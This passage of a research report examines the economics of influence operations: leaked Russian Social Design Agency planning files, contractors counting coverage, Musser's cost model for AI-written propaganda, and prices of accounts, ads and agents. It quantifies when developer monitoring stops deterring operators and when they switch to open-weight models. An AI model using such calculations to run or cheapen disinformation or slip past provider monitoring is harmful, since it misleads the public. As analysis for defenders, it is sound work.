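Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 of the leaked documents for Lund University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They concluded that Doppelganger had less impact than some Western analyses suggested, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended because the contractor used them to strengthen its own position. "Being discovered is success," they write. According to an essay by onepercentrule in *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, the contractor's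 internal reports cited Western news coverage and fact-checks as proof of the campaign's reach, which helped it obtain more money.

Unlike the agency's own tallies, coverage such as a fact-check in Le Monde comes from outside the operation, so it shows that someone else noticed the material. But it is close to useless as a measure of persuasion, because readers of a fact-check learn about the claim and its falsity together. A client who adds those readers to the campaign's audience is counting people who may have become harder to fool. Operation Overload, a state-linked campaign, emails its forgeries directly to fact-checkers. This would make good sense for a contractor whose client counts this way, although no document shows that this is the reason.

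A second batch of files shows the same habit of counting news coverage. In 2026 Delfi Estonia obtained several dozen documents and screenshots from a chat service that agency staff shared with officials. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, describe a report on a September 2025 operation in which a group of men left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The report ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. After an act of vandalism in Germany, one user of the chat service sent a presidential official a link with the message "Deutsche Welle is writing about us". Neither act needed much text, so counting coverage does not depend on language models.

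Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who had access to the first leak, reached a harsher verdict. In "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", a Foreign Affairs article that he discussed with Lawfare in Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024), he argues that the agency exaggerated its effectiveness to its funders and that anxious Western coverage helped the campaign a great deal.

Rid and the Swedish study agree that observers overrated Doppelganger and that the agency profited from their alarm, but they differ over how seriously to take the agency. Rid emphasises deception inside the Russian system, where officials paid for influence but received only flattering accounts of it. Pamment and Tsurtsumia emphasise the agency's capabilities and its place in a long-term, state-backed information war, in which the failure of one technique matters less. They leave open the possibility that the Kremlin got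 what it paid for.

Whether contractors who collect press coverage are gaming their metrics depends on what the Kremlin wanted. In the leaked files, its officials are enthusiastic about publicity. "The Americans seriously published it. That's a success!" said Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration, about an invented story of child abductions in 2023. Laine and colleagues quote another leaked message, according to which influence campaigns around the world help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower". If the Kremlin wants Russia to look powerful and dangerous, alarmed newspaper articles are part of the result it wants, and a contractor who collects them is not gaming the metrics.

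That argument works for press coverage but not for 33.9 million comments or a quota of 180 memes, which create no image of power unless somebody notices them. It also fits poorly with the targets for opinion polls, which only make sense if the client hoped to change minds. And a contractor whose campaign has failed to change minds has an obvious reason to tell the client that publicity was the aim. Many of the leaked files have no clear author, so the superpower message could be the client's thinking or a sales pitch.

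The officials may also have had their own reasons to accept good news. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer bears the cost of bad work, but Zakharova was spending the state's money and had superiors to satisfy. In one of the chats she was waiting for approval from "SVK", the initials of Kiriyenko's full name. She did confront Gambashidze after the first leak, and gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination with the Presidential Administration* reproduces her questions. She asked why he had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service, but in the leaked messages she did not ask whether his figures were true.

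The agency seems to have kept its contract despite being exposed. The United States sanctioned it in March 2024 and seized the domains that September, but DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a network that has operated continuously since 2022. A client that measured the campaign by how many readers it persuaded might have looked for another contractor, but one that planned to inflame foreign governments might have seen the sanctions as a reason to keep the agency.

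### Monthly targets for 2026

The second leak includes *Projects 2026*, a planning file for eight projects. The blog of the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky published a translation. Media.am, an Armenian site, warned that whoever hacked the agency could have added fabricated documents, but considered the material most likely real. Outside evidence supports some of it. Serbian courts convicted men over the pig heads, and reporters found a website matching one of the planned projects. The file's figures are plans and the agency's own claims about its progress.

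| Project | Monthly targets |
|---|---|
| Fake think tank, four websites | 230 texts, 500 images, 300 social media posts |
| Circles of opinion leaders | 2,000 messages inserted into social media discussions |
| Opinion tracker, France | 1,000 reposts of opposition figures, 5 overviews |
| Knowledge base, Germany | 100 edited articles, 100 graphics, 200 search promotions, 500 "trainings" of AI platforms |
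| Knowledge base, Armenia | The same as for Germany |
| AI News, France | 90 video clips, each adapted for six platforms |
| Russian Wave, three websites | 200 long articles, 200 news items and 500 illustrations, plus translations |
| Yerevan First | 200 long articles, 200 news items, 500 illustrations, 10 videos |

Every target in the table is a number of things to produce or actions to perform. The file sets no targets for readers, followers or changes in opinion. The project on opinion leaders includes a monthly analysis of how messages spread, but it sets no target for that spread.

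The think tank's targets suit a language model well. Each of its four sites is to publish 50 pieces a month that rework or summarise reports from respected institutes, along with six original articles and two original reports. Of the 232 texts this requires each month, which the agency rounded to 230, 200 are based on existing reports. A model can rewrite a report in under a minute. Laine and colleagues found a site called the World Center for Strategic Studies, registered on 30 March 2026, that publishes analyses without naming their authors. The agency's targets don't require the experts a real institute would need to answer questions about its work.

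The knowledge bases are imitations of Wikipedia and a form of chatbot seeding. The agency had already assembled more than 200,000 pages for Germany and 50,000 for Armenia. Staff are to edit articles to suit the Kremlin, raise them in search results and "train" six AI platforms on them 500 times a month. The file does not define "train". An outsider cannot retrain another company's model, so the word may mean pasting the articles into chatbots or asking questions that lead to them, which would have little direct effect on the answers other people receive.

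Chatbot seeding is unusual among influence techniques because a contractor can test the result at almost no cost. Staff could put the same 20 questions to the six platforms every month and count the answers that draw on the agency's pages. Outside audits have found that chatbots repeat planted claims on subjects that few reliable sources cover, so the test would sometimes show success. The agency instead set a target for the number of trainings. The file is only a summary, so the agency may have planned to measure answers elsewhere. If it didn't, the training target is the strongest sign in either leak that the client was buying activity rather than results.

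The leaks are weaker evidence about the effect of AI. They show that a contractor measured its work by counts, but not that those counts grew because text became cheaper. No project appears in both leaks with comparable targets, and the 33.9 million comments could have come from simple bots that repeated a few hundred sentences. Even the 2026 targets are not very high. A newsroom with a few dozen people could write 400 articles a month for Yerevan First without AI, so a model would mainly let the agency use fewer people.

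### Fifty tweets at a time

The Kenyan marketer's political tweets, produced commercially in batches of 50 for an unknown client, are a clearer example of generated text as a countable product. Anthropic found no government involvement, and the tweets reached no real audience.

A round number like 50 suggests that the posts were written to fill an order. Someone trying to win an argument on Twitter would write as many posts as the argument needed, and would change course after seeing which ones drew replies. The marketer's use of the same template for shops and politics also suggests order-filling, because it makes a political tweet a standard item with a standard price.

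The batch size of 50 has a more innocent explanation. People who use language models often ask for round numbers out of habit. Organisers of Kenyan hashtag campaigns have also long handed out prepared tweets for many people to post at once, so a batch of 50 could have supplied 50 accounts in a campaign actually judged by whether its hashtag trended. Without the contract, nobody can tell whether the client paid for tweets, for the hashtag or for a month of the marketer's time. The case shows that a freelancer can produce political text in fixed lots for no audience, but not that a state would pay for it.

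### The apartment in Dubai

Critics of the metrics view can point to stories from the same Russian system that reached a large public. In June 2025 a video posing as a report by Al Arabiya, a Saudi-owned news network, falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) traced the video to the Social Design Agency through an internal report in the second leak. The leaked chats tie the campaign to a presidential official, so it counts as state-directed.

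The internal report is dated 9 June, five days after the video first appeared online. It estimated that the story "could have reached" 86 million views worldwide, 21 million of them among English speakers, and credited 19 "project contractors" with more than ten million. Nobody has verified either figure. Laine and colleagues describe the 86 million as a total that the agency claimed, but the report's wording makes it an estimate.

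Outsiders can see some of the audience, however. RFE/RL found one post on X by a former candidate for the British Parliament with about two million views, and another post with about 1.5 million. Together they account for 4% of the 86 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so many of those people may have scrolled past, and some will have seen the post long after the internal report. Even if the real audience was much smaller, this is far more attention than most influence operations receive. The leaked report does not name the 19 contractors, so nobody can say whether either account belonged to one of them.

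The hoax shows that a report can exaggerate a real success. An agency that claims 86 million views when the true figure is ten million has inflated its numbers, but it has also shown a lie to many people. Investigators who dismiss a contractor because its reports are inflated could miss the item that worked.

The Social Design Agency may not deserve the credit. gnidaproject, which follows Russian disinformation, argues that a different team, known to researchers as Storm-1516, wrote the internal report. That team specialises in staged videos and invented scandals. On this reading, Zakharova oversaw several contractors, including one that filled quotas for memes and articles and another that placed a few sensational stories with people who already had followers. gnidaproject notes that Storm-1516 also highlighted debunkings and their reach in its reports, so the more successful team presented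 its work in the same way.

Because hits are rare and unpredictable, paying for many attempts can make sense for a client who wants one, but only if the additional items are as good as the rest. If one item in 1,000 spreads widely, an agency that produces 1,000 items a month can expect one hit, and an agency that produces 10,000 can expect ten. But if the agency reaches 10,000 by generating filler, and each item's chance of success falls to one in 20,000, it can expect only one hit every two months, even though a client who counts items would see a tenfold improvement.

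Contractors can also raise their numbers by claiming credit for successes they did not produce. According to FinChannel, the 2024 files describe the agency as the creator of a meme mocking Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and users reshared 86,000 times. That may be true, since the agency made thousands of memes and any of them could have spread. But agency staff also linked their campaign to an article in which Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the US Congress, suggested that American weapons sent to Ukraine had reached Hamas. Many Americans opposed aid to Ukraine without any Russian influence. An agency that monitors thousands of opinion leaders will always find some who say what the client wants to hear, and adding them to a report costs even less than generating text.

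The Dubai story needed one short video and a few sentences of text, so cheaper writing would have saved the operation very little. The story spread through 19 contractors and through bloggers with audiences in the millions.

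## How much of an operation's cost is text

The Dubai hoax needed almost no writing, but a company that employs a roomful of commenters could save a lot by replacing them with a language model. The saving depends on how much the model lowers the cost of each post and on what share of the budget went to writing posts.

### Musser's cost model

Micah Musser of Georgetown University estimated the cost per post in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). The paper uses five quantities to compare paying people to write short social media posts with paying them to review posts written by a model.

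| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of generating one post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Usable share, the fraction of outputs an operator can post without rewriting | 0 to 1 |

A post written by hand costs w ÷ L. A reviewer gets through αL outputs an hour, so each output costs w ÷ (αL) in wages plus IC for the model. Because the operator also pays for the outputs it throws away, the cost of a usable post is

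(w ÷ (αL) + IC) ÷ p.

The model saves money when this is less than w ÷ L. Wages are so much larger than the cost of generation that the condition is roughly p > 1/α. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, about one output in five has to be usable.

The wages come from reporting on two state-linked Russian organisations, the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, which appears to be connected to it. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency's Twitter operators posted only five or six times an hour. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges. A hand-written post cost 44 cents on average, with a range of six cents to $1.91. On average, the model began to save money when 25% of its output was usable, and 95% of the estimates fell between 12% and 51%.

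Nearly all the uncertainty about that threshold comes from α, the weakest estimate in the model. Musser took its range from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. At the midpoints of the ranges, a person takes four minutes to write a comment and 40 seconds to generate and review one. These times seem plausible for 30 words, though a careless reviewer could be much faster.

GPT-3 probably met the threshold already. In the propaganda experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 16 of its 18 articles made the intended point, so 89% were usable by that standard. That is a low standard, but so is Musser's, which counts text as usable even if it needs light editing.

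If 75% of the generated posts were usable, Musser expected an operator to save about $3 million on ten million posts (95% range: $430,000 to $9.4 million), or a little over two thirds of the cost of writing them. Some states do work on this scale. Musser estimated from the size of Twitter's files on campaigns it had removed that accounts affiliated with Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, and accounts affiliated with Turkey about 15 million. But many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automatic quotations from the Quran, and a language model cannot save much on those.

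The calculation also leaves out the cost of accounts, because Musser assumed an existing propaganda outlet that had already paid for them. It holds the number of posts fixed, so it measures what an operator saves on a given job but can't predict how many more posts the operator will order. Musser speculates that some employers might not want the saving. For example, a government department whose rewards depend on the size of its staff might prefer to keep its writers.

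### The same calculation at late-2026 prices

Musser's model prices are out of date. In 2023 GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still listed GPT-4 at that price in September 2026, alongside far cheaper models. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the company had cut the price of its cheapest current model by about 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. By late September OpenAI was selling the next version, GPT-6 Luna, for 50 cents per million, so a dollar bought 50,000 posts of 40 tokens each.

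Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at the same 50 cents. Doubleword, which runs open-weight models for customers, charges 18 cents for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

The best models have hardly become cheaper per token. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, close to what GPT-4 cost in 2023. If Astra produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each post, the post would cost about five cents. An operator who used the best model for every comment would therefore still have a noticeable bill.

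Putting Luna's price into Musser's equations, with everything else unchanged, lowers the average threshold from about 25% to 20% and raises the expected saving on ten million posts from roughly $3.1 million to $3.2 million. Generation is more than a hundred times cheaper than with GPT-4, but the operator saves only about 5% more because nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewers' wages.

### Checking and not checking

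Suppose writing a post by hand costs 50 cents, generating one costs a tenth of a cent, and checking the generated post costs ten cents. Each generated post then costs 10.1 cents, usable or not, so using the model is cheaper than writing by hand once more than about 20% of its posts are usable (10.1 ÷ 50).

| Method | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 50 cents |
| Generated and checked, 75% usable | 13.47 cents |
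| The same, with free generation | 13.33 cents |
| The same, with 95% usable | 10.63 cents |
| The same, with checking twice as fast | 6.80 cents |
| Generated and not checked, 75% usable | 0.13 cents |

Each variation except the last row changes one thing from the second row. Making the text free saves just over a tenth of a cent, while checking twice as fast saves almost seven cents. Better models therefore help an operator more than cheaper ones, because they produce fewer outputs to discard and fewer mistakes to look for.

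The largest saving comes from not checking the posts. At Luna's price, ten million unchecked posts would cost about $200, compared with $4.4 million for posts written by hand at Musser's average. If the usable share is still 75%, 2.5 million of the unchecked posts would be unusable. These might argue for the wrong side, answer a different comment or contain only the model's refusal to write. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusals in April 2023. The operators of DC Weekly left the model's instructions in their articles.

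Checking posts is worthwhile only if a bad post does more damage than it costs to catch. At 10 cents per check, catching one bad post costs 40 cents on average when 75% of outputs are usable, $2 when 95% are, and $10 when 99% are. As models improve, an operator has less reason to check, even though each remaining mistake is as embarrassing as before.

Losing a new account that nobody follows does an operator little harm. A human editor is worth having for an account with tens of thousands of followers, and for any account that could lead investigators to the rest of the network. Musser thought full automation might already be workable in 2023 for campaigns meant only to distract people.

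Operators can also have a second model check the text. On Luna, a check with 500 tokens of input, including instructions, and 20 tokens of output costs about 0.006 cents. The second model could catch refusals and posts in the wrong language, which are the easiest errors to find. It would be less reliable at judging whether a joke will offend people in the target country, particularly if the first model made the same misjudgement.

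### Monitoring and custom models

Developers of hosted models can raise an operator's costs by closing its accounts. Musser assumed that a worker would need between half an hour and two hours to get the operator running again after each closure, at an average cost of about $6.84. If a developer detects one output in 1,000, that adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of each output. The developer would have to detect about 4% of outputs to make an operator give up a model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time and go back to writing by hand.

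Open-weight models make monitoring a weaker deterrent. An operator who can download a model that is 90% as good will switch to it once the hosted model's detection rate reaches roughly 0.2%. Musser estimates that monitoring could then add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts. The paper also gives $740,000 for two models with usable shares of 75% and 70%, but that gap is smaller, so switching should cost less. With Musser's own ranges, the equation gives about $100,000.

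The ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement behaved much as this predicts, since the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT. Musser's penalty is probably too low for such a user, though, because it covers only the time needed to open a new account. OpenAI also published a description of the operation, and the model doesn't include any cost for that exposure.

Musser found little reason for a state to train its own language model for propaganda. The paper compares adapting an open-weight model for $600, after which 85% of its output is usable, with training a model from scratch for $4.6 million, after which all of its output is usable. A state would recover the extra cost of training only after about 410 million posts, with a 95% range of 82 million to 1.1 billion. King and colleagues' estimate for the whole Chinese government is around that size, but those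 posts came from many separate offices, none of which would recover the cost alone. A state might still want its own model for secrecy or control, which the cost comparison doesn't include.

### From the cost of a post to the cost of an operation

If text accounts for a share s of an operation's budget, making the text free saves at most that share. The operation could instead keep spending the same amount and publish more. If all its other costs rise in proportion to output, it can multiply its output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is 1.18 for a share of 15%, 2 for 50% and 5 for 80%.

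The limit on output is looser than the firm limit on savings. An account that posts five times a day can post ten times at almost no extra cost, at least until the platform notices. If an agency's designers and account managers are waiting for copy, faster writing could also raise output by more than the formula allows.

The state-directed Social Design Agency seems to spend a small share of its budget on text. It reportedly has more than 100 staff, including eight writers and editors and seven translators. If everyone earned the same, those 15 people would account for at most 15% of the payroll. VSquare reported that the agency had eight "commentators". If they are not among those 15, the maximum rises to 23%. Some of the agency's remote workers may also write, which would raise it further.

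Headcount probably overstates text's share of the cost, because writers are among the lower-paid employees. At the wages a former writer recalled from Dialog, the agency's partner, the 15 writers would cost about 1.4 million rubles a month, or about $16,000 at the 2024 exchange rate of about 90 rubles to the dollar.

Political consultants earn much more than Dialog's writers. Russian Election Monitor's *Operation Legitimacy* describes the budget of a Russian governor's election campaign that involved CROS, a contractor with more than €29 million in state-linked government contracts. Twelve campaign staff, among them a "chief ideologist", were to receive €540,000 for six months. That is €7,500 each a month, as much as several of Dialog's writers cost. The budget included €30,000 for "counter-propaganda". This was a domestic election campaign with street pickets and lawyers, so it is only a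 loose guide to what foreign operations cost, but the pay gap is still large enough to matter.

Text made up a larger share of the Internet Research Agency's costs in its early years. Musser cites a 2014 report that put the agency's annual budget at $10 million and its staff at 600, with half the budget to be paid in cash, probably as salaries. Even if every employee had done nothing but write, text would have accounted for about half the budget. Paying reviewers would offset part of the saving from generated text. At Musser's average net saving of about two thirds of the cost of text, the agency would have cut its total costs by roughly a third.

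A small comment shop could save a larger share of its costs. Suppose the imaginary port campaign pays its freelancers 50 cents for each of 6,000 comments, or $3,000 a month. It also pays a translator $700 and an account manager $1,000, and spends $300 on accounts and promotion. Writing and translation make up $3,700 of the $5,000 total, or 74%. If a model and a reviewer replaced the freelancers and translator, at 13.5 cents per usable comment, the campaign would cost about $2,100. Without the reviewer, it would cost just over $1,300, nearly all of it for the account manager, accounts and promotion.

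However, some operations pay people to post text they didn't write. In the Kenyan hashtag campaigns, which were run commercially for an unknown client, the organisers supplied the posts and paid each participant a few dollars for an account and some time spent posting. Free text would have saved those organisers almost nothing, but software that could run convincing accounts would have replaced most of their workforce.

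Intermediaries may also take some of a budget before it buys anything. Veridica's *The shadow factory of influence*, an opinion article about state-linked Russian money in Moldova, describes payments that pass through Kyrgyz, Armenian and Turkish firms, each taking a commission of 10% to 15%. Three such commissions would take 27% to 39% of the original sum. At those rates, an operation with the Social Design Agency's staffing would lose more to intermediaries than it spent on text.

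### The price of accounts

Platforms usually text people a code before letting them open an account, and there is a large market for ways to receive those codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

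| Platform or country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |

Verifying the port campaign's 300 accounts would cost $30 on X and about $300 on WhatsApp. Generating its 6,000 comments a month on Luna, at 60 tokens each plus the instructions, would cost 19 cents, about the price of verifying two accounts on X. Accounts used to cost little compared with the writers' wages, but they now cost much more than the text.

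These prices cover only part of what an account costs. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Suppliers with higher success rates tend to use physical SIM cards, which are hard for platforms to distinguish from an ordinary customer's. An account then needs a believable history, an internet connection that doesn't expose it, and somebody to replace it when the platform removes it. Musser notes that maintaining many accounts often costs more than producing the content.

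Demand can also raise the price. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Accounts on those apps show a phone number, so an operator who wants to look local needs a local number. The researchers found no such increase for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can post about American politics without most readers noticing. High prices in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to SIM costs and photo ID rules, may therefore protect local messaging groups more than public comment threads.

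Ready-made engagement was cheap before ChatGPT. A 2022 study that the university cites found that about ten euros would buy 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. That price, five cents a comment, includes the account that posts it and is about a ninth of Musser's average for writing a comment by hand. In a later test by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, €252 bought 17,442 fake comments on advertisements, along with more than 200,000 views and 200 likes, so the comments cost at most 1.4 cents each. Comments sold at that price are presumably generic, so a language model saves an operator the most when the wording has to fit a particular argument or thread.

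### Advertising, hosting and paid influencers

Reaching a real reader costs far more than buying a fake view. The Social Design Agency spent $338,000 on at least 8,000 Facebook advertisements between August 2023 and November 2024, according to Kyiv Post. CheckFirst counted roughly 123,000 clicks in the European Union, which works out to about $2.75 a click, compared with about a hundredth of a cent for a fake view.

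The advertising cost an average of $21,000 a month, more than the estimated $16,000 for all 15 of the agency's writers, editors and translators. Writing 8,000 short advertisements by hand at 44 cents each would have cost about $3,500, or 1% of the cost of showing them, so free text would have made almost no difference to this part of the budget.

Established outlets and journalists charge even more. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* analyses financial tables from a state-linked Russian influence network known as the Company. The tables list payments to journalists and media outlets of up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. In May 2024 the network also set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run the radio station in the Central African Republic that a Claude user later supplied with scripts.

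GPT-6 Astra can write a 1,000-word article for about seven cents, plus the cost of any reasoning. A client who pays $600 for an article in Benin is buying a place in a publication that people already read. The tables cover journalists and outlets. Social media influencers may charge different fees, but they also charge for an audience they have already built.

Hosting is harder to price. An ordinary domain name costs around ten dollars a year, so the addresses for LKM's 70 fake news sites, a commercial operation with an unknown client, would have cost only about $700 a year. The larger expense is probably the labour of keeping such sites online. DomainTools describes the Doppelganger network as built to keep operating, with more emphasis on resilient infrastructure than on short-term visibility. Someone has to register new addresses, copy the sites and redirect readers whenever a government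 or hosting company takes a domain away.

Other media also cost more to generate than text. OpenAI charges ten cents a second for video from its Sora 2 model, so a one-minute clip costs $6, not counting failed attempts. If each clip ran a minute, the 90 clips a month in the Social Design Agency's plan for France would cost $540, while hundreds of long articles generated with Luna would cost less than a dollar.

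### What agents make cheaper

AI agents can do some of an operation's work besides writing text, so AI can affect a larger share of the budget than the share spent on text.

| Input | What an agent can do | What the operator still has to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Register them, write profiles, post and reply | Phone numbers and internet connections that platforms accept |
| Websites | Build them, copy them and move them to new addresses | Domains and hosting |
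| Advertising | Write and test many versions | Space in front of readers |
| Influencers and journalists | Find them, contact them and draft the material | Their fee |
| Monitoring and reporting | Read replies, count posts and write summaries | Someone to decide what to do next |

Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens. The session costs 58 cents, less than half the lowest hourly wage in Musser's range. A session with the same number of tokens on Haiku 5.5 would cost about nine cents.

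Operating websites takes more tokens than that. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 input tokens to each request. If an agent makes 100 requests in an hour, the tools add $2.64 at the full Opus price, or about 13 cents if the developer's system can reuse the stored instructions. At the full price, the hour would cost about $3.20 in total, more than Cyber Front Z offered its commenters. Agents have therefore cut the cost of running accounts much less than models have cut the cost of writing, unless the operator uses a small model or sets up the software efficiently. But an agent can work all night and manage several accounts at once, so an hour of its time may be worth more than an hour of a freelancer's.

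Agents cannot remove the costs of getting past other people's defences or reaching their audiences. IntelEye, a commercial operation with an unknown client, had agents but reported that only about a tenth of the accounts it bought for them worked.

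## What clients pay for and what they can check

A contractor that replaces its writers with a model saves money straight away, but the public sees a difference only if the contractor spends the savings on something that reaches them. Whether it does so depends largely on how the client pays.

Suppose the imaginary port campaign has grown to 10,000 comments a month, and a model with an occasional human check cuts the cost of each from 50 cents to five cents. The agency's monthly writing bill falls from $5,000 to $500.

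### The same saving under different contracts

Under a fixed fee with a quota, the ministry pays $6,000 a month for 10,000 comments. After paying for the writing, the agency used to have $1,000 left for accounts, management and profit, and it now has $5,500. The agency could publish more comments, but the ministry wouldn't pay extra for them.

Under a piece rate of 60 cents, the agency earned ten cents on each handwritten comment. Extra comments cost more, because platforms suspend accounts that post too often and the agency has to replace them. If replacement accounts add 20 cents to the cost of every comment beyond 10,000, an extra handwritten comment costs 70 cents and loses the agency ten cents, while a generated one costs 25 cents and earns it 35. The agency will therefore keep adding generated comments until replacement accounts cost 55 cents a comment or the ministry's money runs out.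 With a ceiling of $9,000 a month, the money runs out at 15,000 comments.

Now suppose the ministry pays for results, at $3 for each real visitor to the campaign's website, and the 10,000 comments bring in 2,000 visitors. The agency can spend the $4,500 it no longer pays its writers on advertising. At $2.75 a click, roughly what the Social Design Agency's Facebook advertisements cost, that buys about 1,640 more visitors. The agency might also post more comments, but only while they still brought people in. Reach rises by about four fifths, but the ministry's bill also rises, and the agency still keeps most of the saving. Only an agency that was short of money would increase its reach this way, because those visitors were profitable before text became cheap and an agency with plenty of cash would already have bought them.

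When the contract comes up for renewal, rival agencies can use the same model. If $1,000 still covers everything except writing, a rival can offer 10,000 comments for $1,500. It could also offer 100,000 comments for the old fee of $6,000 if it found enough accounts.

| Contract | Comments a month | Ministry pays | Left after writing, extra accounts and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before text became cheap | 10,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
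| Fixed fee and quota | 10,000 | $6,000 | $5,500 |
| Piece rate, $9,000 ceiling | 15,000 | $9,000 | $7,250 |
| Payment per visitor | 10,000 | About $10,900 | About $5,900 |
| Rebid with a lower fee | 10,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Rebid with a higher quota, ignoring extra accounts | 100,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |

Cheap text therefore raises volume most when the client pays per item or has put the contract out to competitive bidding again. Under a fixed quota, it may only raise the contractor's profit. How long that extra profit lasts depends on competition between contractors. The Shanghai police invited bids openly, but a client that wants to keep its campaign secret can approach only a few firms and may keep paying the old price for years.

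### The terms that have become public

Complete contracts rarely become public, so outsiders have to infer the terms from instructions, budgets and sales offers. Most of these terms look like quotas. The Shanghai police ordered a set number of accounts each month, and the Social Design Agency's plans for 2026 set monthly numbers of texts and images. In the Rudnev campaign, which was commercial, the hired operator had to post 20 times a day from each account, but the client and the way the operator was paid are unknown. The clearest piece rates are the old ones in Changsha and Hengyang.

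More recent prompts also contain round numbers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who wrote in the terminology of China's public security system and often asked ChatGPT for a specific number of short comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for, so the case can only be called state-linked. The users may have been filling a quota, or they may have chosen round numbers for convenience.

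Rybar, the state-linked Russian network, offered packages of services that included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the related proposals, so they may never have become contracts.

Some clients pay for placement. ADF Magazine's *Angola Disrupts Russian Influence Effort* (2026) reports the Angolan government's claim that Russian operatives paid local journalists as much as $24,000 to plant stories. By that account the case is state-linked, because one of the first operatives to arrive had ties to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. Payment can also be in kind. Anthropic reports that the operators behind Radio Lengo Songo, the station in the Central African Republic, got material onto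 the national broadcaster by giving places on a Russian training programme in return for airtime. A client can check that either kind of placement ran by reading the newspaper or listening to the broadcast.

None of these terms links a contractor's pay to what readers did or thought. The Social Design Agency had targets for opinion polls, but it is unclear whether its fee depended on them. If quotas are as common as they seem, cheap text first raises contractors' profits, and volume rises later, if clients notice that prices have fallen.

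### Scoring staff and polishing reports

Operators also use models to manage staff and account for the work. The state-directed operation in the Central African Republic is the most detailed example. Anthropic linked the person running it to Politology, an influence network that grew out of Wagner and is thought to have come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. The operator had Claude write scoring rubrics, a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes, and job descriptions and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

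Reading every article used to take an editor all day, which is one reason managers counted articles instead. A model can read them all in minutes, so managers no longer have to choose between counting all the articles and judging a few. But these scores partly measured political loyalty and could not show what listeners in Bangui thought of the broadcasts. An employee who learns the criteria can also ask another model to write articles that meet them.

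In the Malaysian case, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company, used Claude to help build dashboards that tracked the likes and views for each target. One dashboard let users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The company sold access to a platform that it advertised as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It controlled about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign.

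A million fake views would have cost around €110 at 2022 prices, but they are worth more in a report to a client. A dashboard for another senior official recorded figures in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify because they came from the operators' own software. A client who relied on such a dashboard would see numbers that the seller could set in advance.

The buyer, however, may have knowingly ordered artificial views, because an account that looks popular can impress journalists or rivals. In that case, the contractor is delivering what the buyer ordered, and this becomes metric gaming only when someone higher up takes the total as a count of Malaysian viewers. The company also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it won one. The request supported the prime minister, but nothing in it showed that his office had made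 it, so the case remains a commercial one with an unknown client.

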